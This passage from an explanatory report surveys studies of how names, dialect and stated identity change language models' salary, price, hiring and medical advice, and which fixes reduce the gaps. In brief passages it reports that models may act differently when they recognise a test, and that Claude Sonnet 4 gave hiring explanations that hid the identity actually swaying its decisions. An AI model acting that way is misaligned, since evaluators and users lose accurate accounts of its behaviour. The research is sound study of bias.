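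To check GPT-4o's verdicts, the researchers had 40 people rate each of about 50 pairs of answers to public requests. They did this separately for gender and for each racial comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean that GPT-4o's ratings rose and fell exactly with the average human rating.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Agreement on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
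| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore much more reliable than the racial ones. The largest Llama model in the comparison matched people better on Hispanic names, with a correlation of 0.69, but was no better on gender.

### What the names changed

Answers from GPT-4o mini, the main model in the study, were equally good for all groups of names on measures such as accuracy and clarity. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary of the research, puts the rate of harmful stereotypes at about 0.1 percent overall and up to about 1 percent in some domains for older models. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, particularly stories, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rate. Career advice was among the more affected tasks, though the newer models stayed below 1 percent on every task.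 GPT-4o found fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, but it was worse at judging racial stereotypes.

A separate analysis looked for any consistent difference, harmful or not. When GPT-4o mini gave career advice, the answer to the woman's name had the friendlier tone in 53.5 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Answers to men's names were more often the more detailed ones and more often included advice on long-term planning (51.7 percent for each). None of the ten differences the paper lists for career advice concerns pay.

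Eloundou and colleagues also tested a profile that stated the user's gender, which read "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." It affected the same tasks as names did, but the stereotype scores were lower. This might mean that models are more careful when a user states their gender. However, the researchers compared this profile with one that gave no gender, whereas the name test compared women with men, and that alone could have lowered the scores.

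### The effect of training

The researchers also tested four of the models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the developer rewards preferred answers. They used 19 sets of requests, chosen partly because they had shown bias. Stereotype scores fell on all of them. A line fitted through the results gives the approximate relationship:

final score ≈ slope × score before reinforcement learning.

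The slope was 0.37 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for GPT-4o mini. At these slopes, a task that scored 2 percent before this stage would end at about 0.7 percent in GPT-4 Turbo and under 0.2 percent in GPT-4o mini.

Part of the improvement may come from better answers. The early version of GPT-4o mini answered the question "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for Melissa and with chromosomes for Anthony. The finished model treated it as division for both and answered 11. Better knowledge would not necessarily help with salary requests, which have no single correct answer. The researchers say other changes made after the early versions may also have contributed.

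### How a low rate can hide a salary gap

A model with a low stereotype rate can still give men and women different salary advice. GPT-4o's stereotype rate was below 1 percent on every task in this study, yet in Geiger and colleagues' test it recommended $809 more to men than to women. That test, however, used pronouns instead of names.

One reason is that the grader had instructions to ignore minor differences. Two answers that give the same advice but recommend $140,000 and $145,000 would probably count as equivalent. The quality ratings would not show the gap either, because GPT-4o rated each answer separately and both figures could look reasonable.

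Even a grader that noticed every figure would see little in a single pair. Suppose recommended salaries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000, and men's average is $2,408 higher, the gap in Born and colleagues' first experiment. Then

share of pairs in which the man's figure is higher = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The result is 54.5 percent. The woman's figure would be higher in the other 45.5 percent, so the score could be at most about 9 percent, even if the grader treated every higher figure for a man as a harmful stereotype.

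Even a gap worth thousands of dollars to each person affected would barely change an average across all requests. If one request in 500 asked for a salary figure, a score of 9 percent on those requests would add less than 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

A better test would replay real requests for pay advice, extract the recommended figure from each answer and compare the averages. The gap could still appear in free-form answers, since Born and colleagues found one in open-ended advice.

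OpenAI said in its 2024 summary that the method had become part of its standard evaluations, and its safety reports for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both include a section on first-person fairness. Outside researchers can apply the method to public chats, but only OpenAI can repeat the analysis on its users' private chats.

### A test of pain treatment

A November 2026 medical audit found that identity had almost no effect on recommendations unrelated to money. The audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, covers 17 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models read descriptions of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid.

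The researchers tested stated identities and names separately. In six cases they wrote themselves, the name version gave only the patient's name and age. In 50 cases written by a clinician, it also kept pronouns, so race was the only trait conveyed by the name alone.

None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. The opioid results are less precise. The largest difference in how often a model offered the drug was 10.3 percentage points, and the margins of error include differences of up to about 16 points.

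When the researchers corrected for multiple tests only within each model, six differences remained significant. All six came from stated identities, and in each one Black patients received a higher pain rating or more opioids. The next table shows how the average pain rating for Black patients differed from that for white patients across 17 combinations of model and settings.

| | Stated identity | Name |
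|---|---|---|
| Combinations with higher ratings for Black patients | 15 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Median difference | 0.03 points | 0.02 points |
| Largest difference in favor of Black patients | 0.15 points | 0.08 points |

Unlike Heierli and de Spindler, the researchers also checked how often answers changed when they reran an identical prompt. In the clinician's cases, changing the patient's identity altered the answer only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the prompt did.

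The researchers also showed that a single name can skew the results. When the prompts used names, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. The average difference was 0.133 points compared with Greg Baker but only 0.010 compared with Todd Walsh, the other white man. If the researchers had used only one name per group, they might have mistaken an effect of the name Greg Baker for a racial difference.

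The recommendations varied far more by model than by patient. In the same cases, with a white man as the patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose 6 percent of the time and another 93 percent.

This is reassuring about pain ratings but less informative about salaries, because the description of the case accounted for at least 79 percent of the variation in each model's ratings of the clinician's cases, whereas a request for pay advice may contain few details. In a pilot version that included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models tested repeated that number every time, so the patient's identity could not affect their ratings.

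A similar test could also miss a small pay gap. The researchers could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point, or around 3 percent of a typical rating of 8, but several of the gaps in pay advice are closer to 1 percent. The models also had to give short, structured answers, so the audit doesn't show what they would tell a patient in conversation.

### How often people ask, and what they do next

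Requests for career advice make up a small share of chatbot conversations but are still numerous. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzed about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. About 6 percent asked for guidance on a personal decision. Of these, 26 percent were about careers (roughly 1.5 percent of all the conversations) and 11 percent were about personal finance (roughly 0.6 percent).

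Anthropic's study gives no separate figure for pay or negotiation. It also left out requests for objective information, so it would probably count "What salary should I ask for?" but not "What do nurses earn in Denver?" OpenAI's count of nearly 3 million messages a day about pay in the United States includes both kinds. If ChatGPT had the user's name in 15 percent of those, as it did for chats in general in the earlier study, that would be about 450,000 messages a day. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and people asking about pay may not be typical users.

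Names can reach a chatbot in other ways, such as in a résumé the user wants to improve. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one message under several names can't detect the effects of writing style or subject, which Kearney and colleagues' test could pick up.

Some evidence suggests that people act on what chatbots tell them. A UK AI Security Institute study cited by Anthropic found that people were very likely to follow AI guidance, whether the stakes were low or high. But 22 percent of the people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned that they had also turned to other sources, such as family, friends or professionals. Anthropic says it can't tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

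No name-swap test of pay advice or prices appears to have tracked what users did next. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. These interviews could show how often people follow the advice, but not whether a name changed the advice they got.

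## Why do the tests disagree?

The tests seem to disagree largely because they use different identity signals, requests and models. Weak statistics and chance probably explain some of the rest. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models the same questions while signaling the asker's race and gender in several ways. The choice of signal often changed which group got the better answer.

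### One question, four signals

Tonneau and colleagues expanded 501 questions from Kearney and colleagues' collection into 4,440 questions about whether to see a doctor, 5,000 about what salary to request and 5,000 about whether something was legal. In one salary question, a computer science graduate with three years of freelance experience asks what starting salary to request from a large technology company in Seattle. The models had to answer the salary questions with a single number and the others with yes or no.

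The researchers then added one of four signals to each question:

| Signal | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Name | A note in the chatbot's memory with the user's first name, such as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The question in African American English |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat between a model and a person of that race and gender |
| Stated identity | A note in memory such as "User is a Black male" |

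The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each list for every combination of race and gender. Dialect signaled only race, and the researchers compared each dialect question with the same question in standard American English with no signal. GPT-5 nano translated the questions into the dialect, and a native speaker checked every phrase. In total, the researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and OLMo 2 7B, a small model with public training data.

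For each question, researchers calculated how much a signal of the asker's race, such as a name, changed the answer compared with no signal. The same type of signal produced almost identical changes for Black and white askers (correlation 0.98). Changes were less similar across different types of signal for the same group (0.66). For names, the correlation between Black and white askers was about 0.99. Adding "User name is Tyrone" therefore changed the answers in nearly the same way as adding "User name is Todd", so most of the change came from including a name at all.

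### When two signals point in opposite directions

To compare groups, Tonneau and colleagues calculated an outcome ratio:

outcome ratio = average outcome for Black askers / average outcome for white askers.

The outcome is the recommended figure for salary questions and the share of "yes" answers for the others. A ratio of 1 means no gap, and a ratio of 1.02 means the average outcome was 2 percent higher for Black askers. The researchers calculated a similar ratio for women and men.

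The researchers tested three models on three topics, for nine combinations. They counted a reversal when two signals gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 and their 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. They found reversals in eight of the nine combinations for race and eight of nine for gender, including every salary combination. The next table shows the lowest and highest ratios for salaries across signals.

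| Model | Black to white | Women to men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.999 to 1.018 | 0.999 to 1.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 to 1.015 | 0.976 to 1.007 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.920 to 1.006 | 0.976 to 1.004 |

Many of these reversals are small. On a $90,000 salary, GPT-5.2's race ratios would mean between $90 less and $1,620 more for a Black asker. With millions of prompts, even small differences can be statistically significant. The definition of a reversal also doesn't require both ratios to differ clearly from 1, so one signal may show a gap while the other shows almost none.

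The researchers also estimated how often a test with only one signal would mislead. For each combination of topic and model, they took the conclusion that most signals supported and counted the signals that disagreed with it. For race, 23 of 71 results (32.4 percent) disagreed, and for gender, 14 of 62 (22.6 percent) did. The rates for salaries alone were similar, at 8 of 24 for race and 6 of 21 for gender.

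These percentages depend on treating the majority as correct. The three lists of names supplied three of the seven or eight votes in most combinations, and they nearly always agreed. This helps explain why names rarely disagreed with the majority, while dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race. A signal that showed no gap also counted as disagreeing if the majority showed one, so not every disagreement was a gap in the opposite direction.

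On average, changing only a first name made little difference to the advice, with ratios close to 1. Heierli and de Spindler found the same for salary emails. Stated identities and dialect produced larger gaps more often than names did.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers looked for differences by gender, race and age on eight tasks, 24 combinations in all. Names in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24. When users stated their identity in their own message, there was a significant difference in 20. The researchers suggest that a model may take such a statement as a request for tailored advice.

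Weeber and colleagues found correlations above 0.98 between the salary advice given under different signals, and concluded that the choice of signal had little impact. But salaries vary so much between jobs that the correlation would be high even if one signal consistently changed the recommended salary by 1 or 2 percent. In the same test, stating an older age raised the recommended salary by up to $5,000.

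### What a model infers from a name

Names may have little average effect because models often don't connect them with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the three models to classify the user behind each prompt as Black, White or Unknown. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the signal was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Signal | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
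| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Name, depending on the list | 8.6% to 35.6% | 4.7% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Past conversation | 0.2% | 0.1% to 1.7% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 did best with a list that included Jamarcus and Shaquana, and worst with one that included Jackson and Naomi. All of these rates are far below the 90 percent or more that Gaebler and colleagues found for most models. Their applications included surnames as well as first names, which gave the models a stronger signal of race. Two name-swap tests can therefore use names that seem equally "Black" but convey race to the model to very different degrees.

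The researchers then estimated how the model's inference was related to its advice:

salary = baseline for the question + a × (model infers Black) + b × (signal suggests Black) + c × (reading level) + remaining variation.

The coefficient *a* compares prompts the model read as Black with those it read as white, *b* compares the signals the researchers intended, and *c* is the change for each additional school grade of reading difficulty.

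| Model | Model infers Black | Signal suggests Black | Each grade of reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +$1,239 | +$238 | −$254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +$427 | +$164 | +$110 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +$339 | +$150 | +$400 |

All three models recommended higher salaries to users they inferred to be Black. Kearney and colleagues found the opposite when they added similar questions to real conversations, although they tested different models.

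If GPT-5.2's estimate applies to names, it would explain why the average gap is small. Suppose the model adds $1,239 whenever it reads a name as Black and nothing otherwise. The average gap from this cause would then be 0.356 × $1,239, or about $441, with the best-recognized list and about $107 with the least recognized one.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. By a rough count, about three-quarters of the salary prompts that GPT-5.2 read as Black stated the user's race outright, so the $1,239 may mostly reflect those statements. The model also inferred race in a separate prompt, so it may not have made that inference while giving advice. When the researchers controlled for more features of the text, such as length and politeness, the estimate for GPT-5.2 was $1,475 but not statistically significant.

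Signals also change a prompt in ways unrelated to race. Past conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five grades, which would lower GPT-5.2's recommendation by around $1,200 for any user. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it recommended salaries 8 percent lower when the question was in African American English. A person who writes in that dialect would get the lower figure whatever race the model inferred.

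### Two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6

A difference in models can't explain every disagreement. Two studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. Born and colleagues found that it recommended targets $15,915 higher for men than for women. Heierli and de Spindler found no clear gender gap across the salary requests of three models, including Claude.

| | Born and colleagues | Heierli and de Spindler |
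|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise a candidate on a target salary and a range | Write the candidate's email with a realistic salary range |
| Signal of gender | First name and matching pronouns | Name only |
| Details of the candidate | Occupation, age and qualifications | A senior role and five to seven years' experience |
| Country | United States | UK and Switzerland |
| Language | English | English and German |
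| Answers from Claude | 20,000 | 960 |

The smaller sample is unlikely to be the reason. Heierli and de Spindler averaged the results of three models, so a modest gap in Claude's emails could go unnoticed. But if Claude alone had requested £3,000 less for women, the average in English would have been £1,000 lower for women, well outside the margin of error of roughly £400. A gap close to Born and colleagues' would have been noticeable unless the other two models had large gaps in the opposite direction.

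Pronouns are one possible explanation. Models can usually infer gender from a common first name, so pronouns add little information, but repeating the signal may make gender more prominent. This fits Weeber and colleagues' results, in which stated identities had far more effect than names. But pronouns don't always produce a large gap. With the same pronouns, Llama's gap in Born and colleagues' test was only $1,594.

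The tasks also differ in how much freedom they leave the model. A target can be ambitious, and Claude's recommended ranges in the American test spanned more than $50,000. Requesting an email that gives a recruiter a "realistic" range probably keeps the model's figures closer to the market rate. Stating the candidate's years of experience would do the same, because it leaves less room for assumptions.

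Country and occupation could matter too, because Claude may have learned a larger gender difference from pay data for the United States or for the jobs in that test. The names in the two studies might also suggest different ages or social classes. Anthropic could have changed the model between the tests, although there is no direct evidence of this.

Neither study tested these explanations separately. A researcher could run both tasks in one country, with the same jobs and names, once with pronouns and once without. If the gap appeared only with pronouns, in both tasks, the pronouns would be the likely cause. If it appeared only in the advice task, the task itself would be the likely cause. The researcher could then test the other explanations by changing the country and the amount of detail one at a time.

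### Why hiring tests often favor women and minorities

Many hiring tests find gaps in the opposite direction from those found in tests of advice on prices and pay. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and asked language models to rate the candidates from 1 to 5.

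The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, again found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. Its *Supplemental Material* reports results for 11 models. If an employer hired everyone above a certain rating, the gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points. The researchers used 20 full names for each group, and adjusting for the effects of individual names left the results largely unchanged,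 so a few unusual names are unlikely to explain them.

These results don't necessarily contradict the pay tests, since Gerszberg and colleagues found that the same set of models gave women higher ratings but lower pay. The contrast with Salinas and colleagues' purchase prompts is even greater. A teaching application contains a lot of information about the candidate, whereas the basic bicycle prompt contains little except a name. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found the reverse, and say that conclusions may depend on both the task and the people being evaluated.

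They also suspect that post-training, which includes alignment tuning, caused the preference for women and minorities. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* by comparing ten models before and after post-training. The models chose between two résumés that stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status.

Before post-training, the models chose women about 3 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates about 2 percent more often than white ones. Post-training raised those gaps to about 13 and 10 percent, but it also more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

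Post-training also led models to impose an extra penalty on women and Black candidates when a résumé had no work experience. Human employers can also assume the worst about some groups when information is missing. This effect may help explain why detailed and sparse prompts produce different results, since a request that gives only a name and a job leaves much more to assume than a résumé without a work history.

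This doesn't fully explain the purchase results, because the chat models that Salinas and colleagues tested had also been post-trained. Developers may train models to avoid the familiar problem of discrimination in hiring without considering what price a model suggests for a used bicycle. Wang and colleagues did not test prices or pay, so this explanation is still a guess.

Results also depend on the age of the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in name. The racial gap reversed direction between generations of models, and some models favored Black-associated names by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Models that favored white-associated names also tended to favor men's names. Two researchers could therefore run the same test correctly and reach opposite conclusions because one used an older model.

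### Names, formats and chance

Some tests would still disagree even if every researcher asked the same question. One unusual name shifts a group's average more when the test uses few names. Facchini used three names for each combination of gender and origin. If a model gave figures $3,000 lower for one of those names than for the other two, the group's average would fall by $1,000. With 50 names, as in each of Tonneau and colleagues' lists, it would fall by $60.

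Researchers can check whether a single name is causing the gap by removing each name in turn and recalculating. *AgentFairBench* (2026) did this with five names per group. The check doesn't show whether five other names would give the same result.

Some tests also make their results look more certain than they are by treating each response, rather than each name, as independent. The same mistake is possible with other signals, such as past conversations. Weeber and colleagues used five past conversations for each group and compared the groups using all the individual responses. They found significant differences in 9 of 24 combinations, but some of these may come from what those few people happened to discuss, and new conversations could produce different gaps.

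The answer format may also matter. Requiring a single number makes gaps easier to measure, but those gaps may differ from the ones in ordinary conversation. In Weeber and colleagues' only open-ended task, writing about political issues, 3 of 18 combinations showed a significant difference, compared with 11 of 18 in a task that required a yes or no. The two tasks also covered different subjects, so the format may not explain why their results differ.

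The cutoff used to turn scores into decisions can change which group does better. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the original applications, a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of white applicants got the top score of 5, but a larger share of white applicants scored at least 4. These estimates were imprecise, and the applicants differed in more than their names, but an employer's choice of cutoff could have the same effect in a name-swap test.

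*FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate money between people, notes that earlier studies reached contradictory results even for the same models. None of them had changed the type of decision while keeping the prompt's structure the same. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Vohra and Ravikiran later compared ratings with rankings in hiring, lending and medical decisions, changing only the applicant's name. The effect of switching formats was about as large as the differences between groups.

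Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, which *FairFund-Bench* lists as another reason results depend on a test's design. A model could be more careful with an obviously artificial prompt that repeats a stereotypical name than it would be with a real user.

Finally, a study that makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. If names have no effect and the comparisons are independent, then

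chance of at least one false result = 1 − (1 − threshold)^(number of comparisons).

Weeber and colleagues used a significance threshold of 1 percent, so 24 comparisons would produce at least one false positive about 21 percent of the time. Their single significant result for names in the system prompt could easily be chance, but their 20 significant results for stated identities are unlikely to be. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between groups, which would produce at least one false positive about 84 percent of the time at the more common threshold of 5 percent. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

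A correction makes small gaps harder to detect. One study may report a 1 percent gap as significant without a correction, while another applies one and reports the same gap as not significant. A reader has to compare the sizes of the gaps and their margins of error to see whether the studies really disagree.

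## What removes the gap?

Adding a closely relevant number to the prompt, such as a car's listed value, removes most of the gap in suggested prices and salaries. Hiding the name also works if nothing else in the text reveals who the person is. Instructions to ignore race and gender looked effective in an early test but failed in more realistic ones. Developers can also edit a model's internal activity. This nearly removed the gap in hiring decisions but has not been tested on pay.

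### Adding facts about the item or the job

Salinas and colleagues compared each basic prompt with two fuller versions. One added a description, and the other added both the description and a reference figure, the number directly relevant to the answer. The car in the description was a 2015 Honda Accord, and its reference figure was a value of $15,000 from Kelley Blue Book, a US price guide. The reference figures for the bicycle and the house were listed values of $500 and $500,000. In the salary prompts, the description gave the candidate's age and years of experience, and the reference figure was their prior salary.

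The table shows how much more GPT-4 suggested on average for white-associated names than for Black-associated names. A minus sign means the average was higher for Black-associated names.

| Request | No details | Description | Description and reference figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | $80 | $4 | under $1 |
| Car | $2,308 | $24 | $146 |
| House | −$3,152 | $26,818 | $263 |
| Security guard's salary | $315 | −$424 | −$76 |
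| Software developer's salary | −$1,340 | −$30 | −$20 |
| Lawyer's salary | −$527 | $2,110 | −$340 |

With a reference figure, the average bicycle offer was $394 for both Black-associated and white-associated names, and house offers of about $449,500 differed by less than $300. Car offers averaged $12,315 for Black-associated names and $12,461 for white-associated names, a gap of $146. The salary gaps that remained were all below 0.3 percent.

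Descriptions alone had less predictable effects. They nearly closed the gaps for bicycles and cars but opened one of almost $27,000 for houses. The description gave the house's size and city (Austin, Texas) but not its neighborhood, and GPT-4 sometimes placed the white seller in a more expensive one. The description also reversed the gender gap for houses, from $44,163 in men's favor to $11,167 in women's.

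For lawyers, GPT-4 suggested $3,638 more for men when the prompt gave only the job, and $5,235 more when it also gave the candidate's age (35) and experience (three years). Nghiem and colleagues' biographies, which also lacked a reference figure, did not reliably narrow pay gaps either.

The same thing happened in chess. When the prompt gave no details about the player, GPT-4 gave men and women an average 50 percent chance of winning. When it described the player as extraordinarily good at anticipating an opponent's moves, the average rose to 85 percent for men and 79 percent for women. GPT-4 apparently gave the same praise more weight when the player was a man.

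Advice can be bad even when the gap is small. Given only a description of the Honda, GPT-4 suggested opening at about $8,200, little more than half the listed value, whatever the seller's name. Adding the value raised the average offer by more than $4,000, which matters far more to a seller than the $146 gap that came with it.

### Why a listed value works better than campaign funds

Once the prompt contains a listed value, the model has little left to decide except how far below it the buyer should start:

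opening offer = listed value × (1 − discount).

If the model uses the listed value this way, the name can affect only the discount. For the car, the average discount was 17.9 percent for sellers with Black-associated names and 16.9 percent for sellers with white-associated names. That one-point difference accounts for the remaining $146 gap, which could still be chance. With 20 names in each group, the gap would be within two standard errors if the standard deviation between names were about $230.

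Chess ratings leave even less room for the name. The prompt gave the named player a rating of 1800 and the opponent one of 1600. A standard formula converts such a difference into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400)).

For a difference of 200 points, the result is 0.76, which was also GPT-4's average answer for every group of names. When the prompt for ranking new athletes included the fact that similar players had placed between 40th and 50th, GPT-4 ranked every athlete 45th.

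No such formula converts campaign funds into a chance of winning. In the city council race, GPT-4 gave candidates with white-associated and Black-associated names the same average chance, 43 percent, with or without a description of the candidate. When Salinas and colleagues added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the average rose to 52 percent for white-associated names but only 45 percent for Black-associated names. The prompt didn't include the opponent's funds, so the name may have influenced whether GPT-4 treated $300,000 as a lot.

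This side effect did not occur in every case. Fundraising totals produced a gap of only one point in the race for mayor and none in the race for senator. In the city council race, GPT-4o gave both groups 62 percent.

GPT-4o's prices followed much the same pattern as GPT-4's. With a description, the gap was $11,106 for houses and $1 for cars. Adding the listed value changed the gap to $1,917 for houses and $63 for cars. A number that nearly determines the answer should also limit the effect of a name in newer models, because the explanation doesn't depend on these older models' particular biases.

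Using prior salary as the reference figure can carry an old pay gap into a new job. In the test, every candidate for a job had the same prior salary, but real candidates don't. GPT-4's average offers were only about 1 to 5 percent above that salary, so a candidate whose last employer underpaid them would probably get a low offer again, even though the name would no longer matter much. An employer could avoid this by using the pay range for the position instead.

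### Telling the model to ignore identity

An instruction is easier to add than a reference figure because the user doesn't have to look anything up. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested instructions on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, a model several generations old, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or make a job offer, and varied the person's age, race and gender. Some prompts stated race and gender, while others indicated them through names and pronouns.

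Without an instruction, Claude favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and it disfavored people over 60. The racial differences were smaller when the prompt used names.

Tamkin and colleagues compared each group with 60-year-old white men:

discrimination score = average log-odds of "yes" for the group − average log-odds of "yes" for 60-year-old white men.

The log-odds of "yes" are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's probability of answering "yes". A score of zero means no difference between the groups. If white men had a 50 percent chance of a "yes", a score of 1 would mean the other group had a 73 percent chance.

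One of the most effective instructions told Claude that the personal details were in the prompt because of a "technical quirk" and asked it to decide as if it had seen a profile without them. Another stressed that discrimination was illegal. Each lowered the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54 percent chance instead of 50 percent.

A model that approved everyone would also show no gap, so the researchers checked how much the instructions changed Claude's decisions. The correlation between decisions with and without the instructions was about 0.92, so Claude was still distinguishing between strong and weak cases in much the same way.

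The score varied about as much between writing styles, such as emotional language or a formal list, as it did between instructions, so an instruction that worked in one prompt might not work in another.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates, using 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changing the names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fairness. In short prompts, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points for all four open models they tested.

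The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Across all the settings, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and they consistently favored Black candidates and women.

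The gap disappeared in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when the researchers asked for a short explanation before the decision. It returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

An employer who read only one of Claude Sonnet 4's explanations would have no reason to suspect that the candidate's name mattered. Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, reasoning that skills from government work would transfer to Meta, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or gender.

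In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 Japanese-language résumés from 1 to 10 under 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average. When the researchers told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, the difference was still 0.137 points, and the reduction could easily be due to chance. The gap remained significant in all five models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

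These instructions had to counteract a preference for women or Black candidates. In the purchase prompts, an instruction would have to counteract lower offers to Black sellers. The hiring results can't show whether that would be easier, so an employer or company should test an instruction in the exact prompt it plans to use.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space may track a feature such as the person's gender.

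The researchers used the following method at every layer, once for race and once for gender:

1. They ran the model on the decision prompts from Tamkin and colleagues' study and averaged the activations for each of two groups, such as white and Black people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differed. They divided each number in the result by its typical variation, then scaled the whole direction to a length of 1.
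3. They measured how far along this direction each group's average lay, and took the midpoint as the neutral value.
4. While the model judged the résumés, they moved every activation to the neutral value along this direction and left its other components unchanged.

For a single direction, the last step is

new activation = activation − (position along the direction − neutral value) × direction.

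In an invented example, the average position is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, so the neutral value is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, and one at 2.5 moves forward by 1.5. Both end up at 4, so the next layer can't use this direction to tell the groups apart. Setting the position to zero is simpler, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The method reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the résumés revealed race only through membership of a college's alumni network, even though the researchers had found the directions using other kinds of text. It removed most of the advantage that historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse had given candidates.

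The next table shows two possible side effects of the edit, each measured before and after it. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The acceptance rates come from the detailed hiring prompts.

| Model | Exam score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
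| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. That probably doesn't explain the whole 13.5-point increase for Gemma 3 12B. If two groups of equal size differ by 12 points, raising the lower group to match the higher one increases the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. A similar edit could close the gap in salary advice but also raise or lower everyone's figure.

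The method may also be less effective for prices. Ma and colleagues disabled parts of Llama 3 8B to reduce racial gaps and found that changes chosen for financial decisions worked poorly for purchases. The bias may therefore rely partly on different associations in different kinds of request.

Most people couldn't use the method because it requires access to a model's internal activity. A company could apply it to an open model it runs itself, but only Anthropic could apply it to Claude. Developers can also change a model through further training, but the results have been mixed. Further training reduced stereotypes in ChatGPT's answers but widened hiring gaps in Wang and colleagues' test.

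### Hiding the name

Leaving a name out of the prompt prevents it from affecting the model's advice. This takes almost no effort in a purchase request, where the asker can write "the seller" instead. Companies that process many documents can use software to find and replace names.

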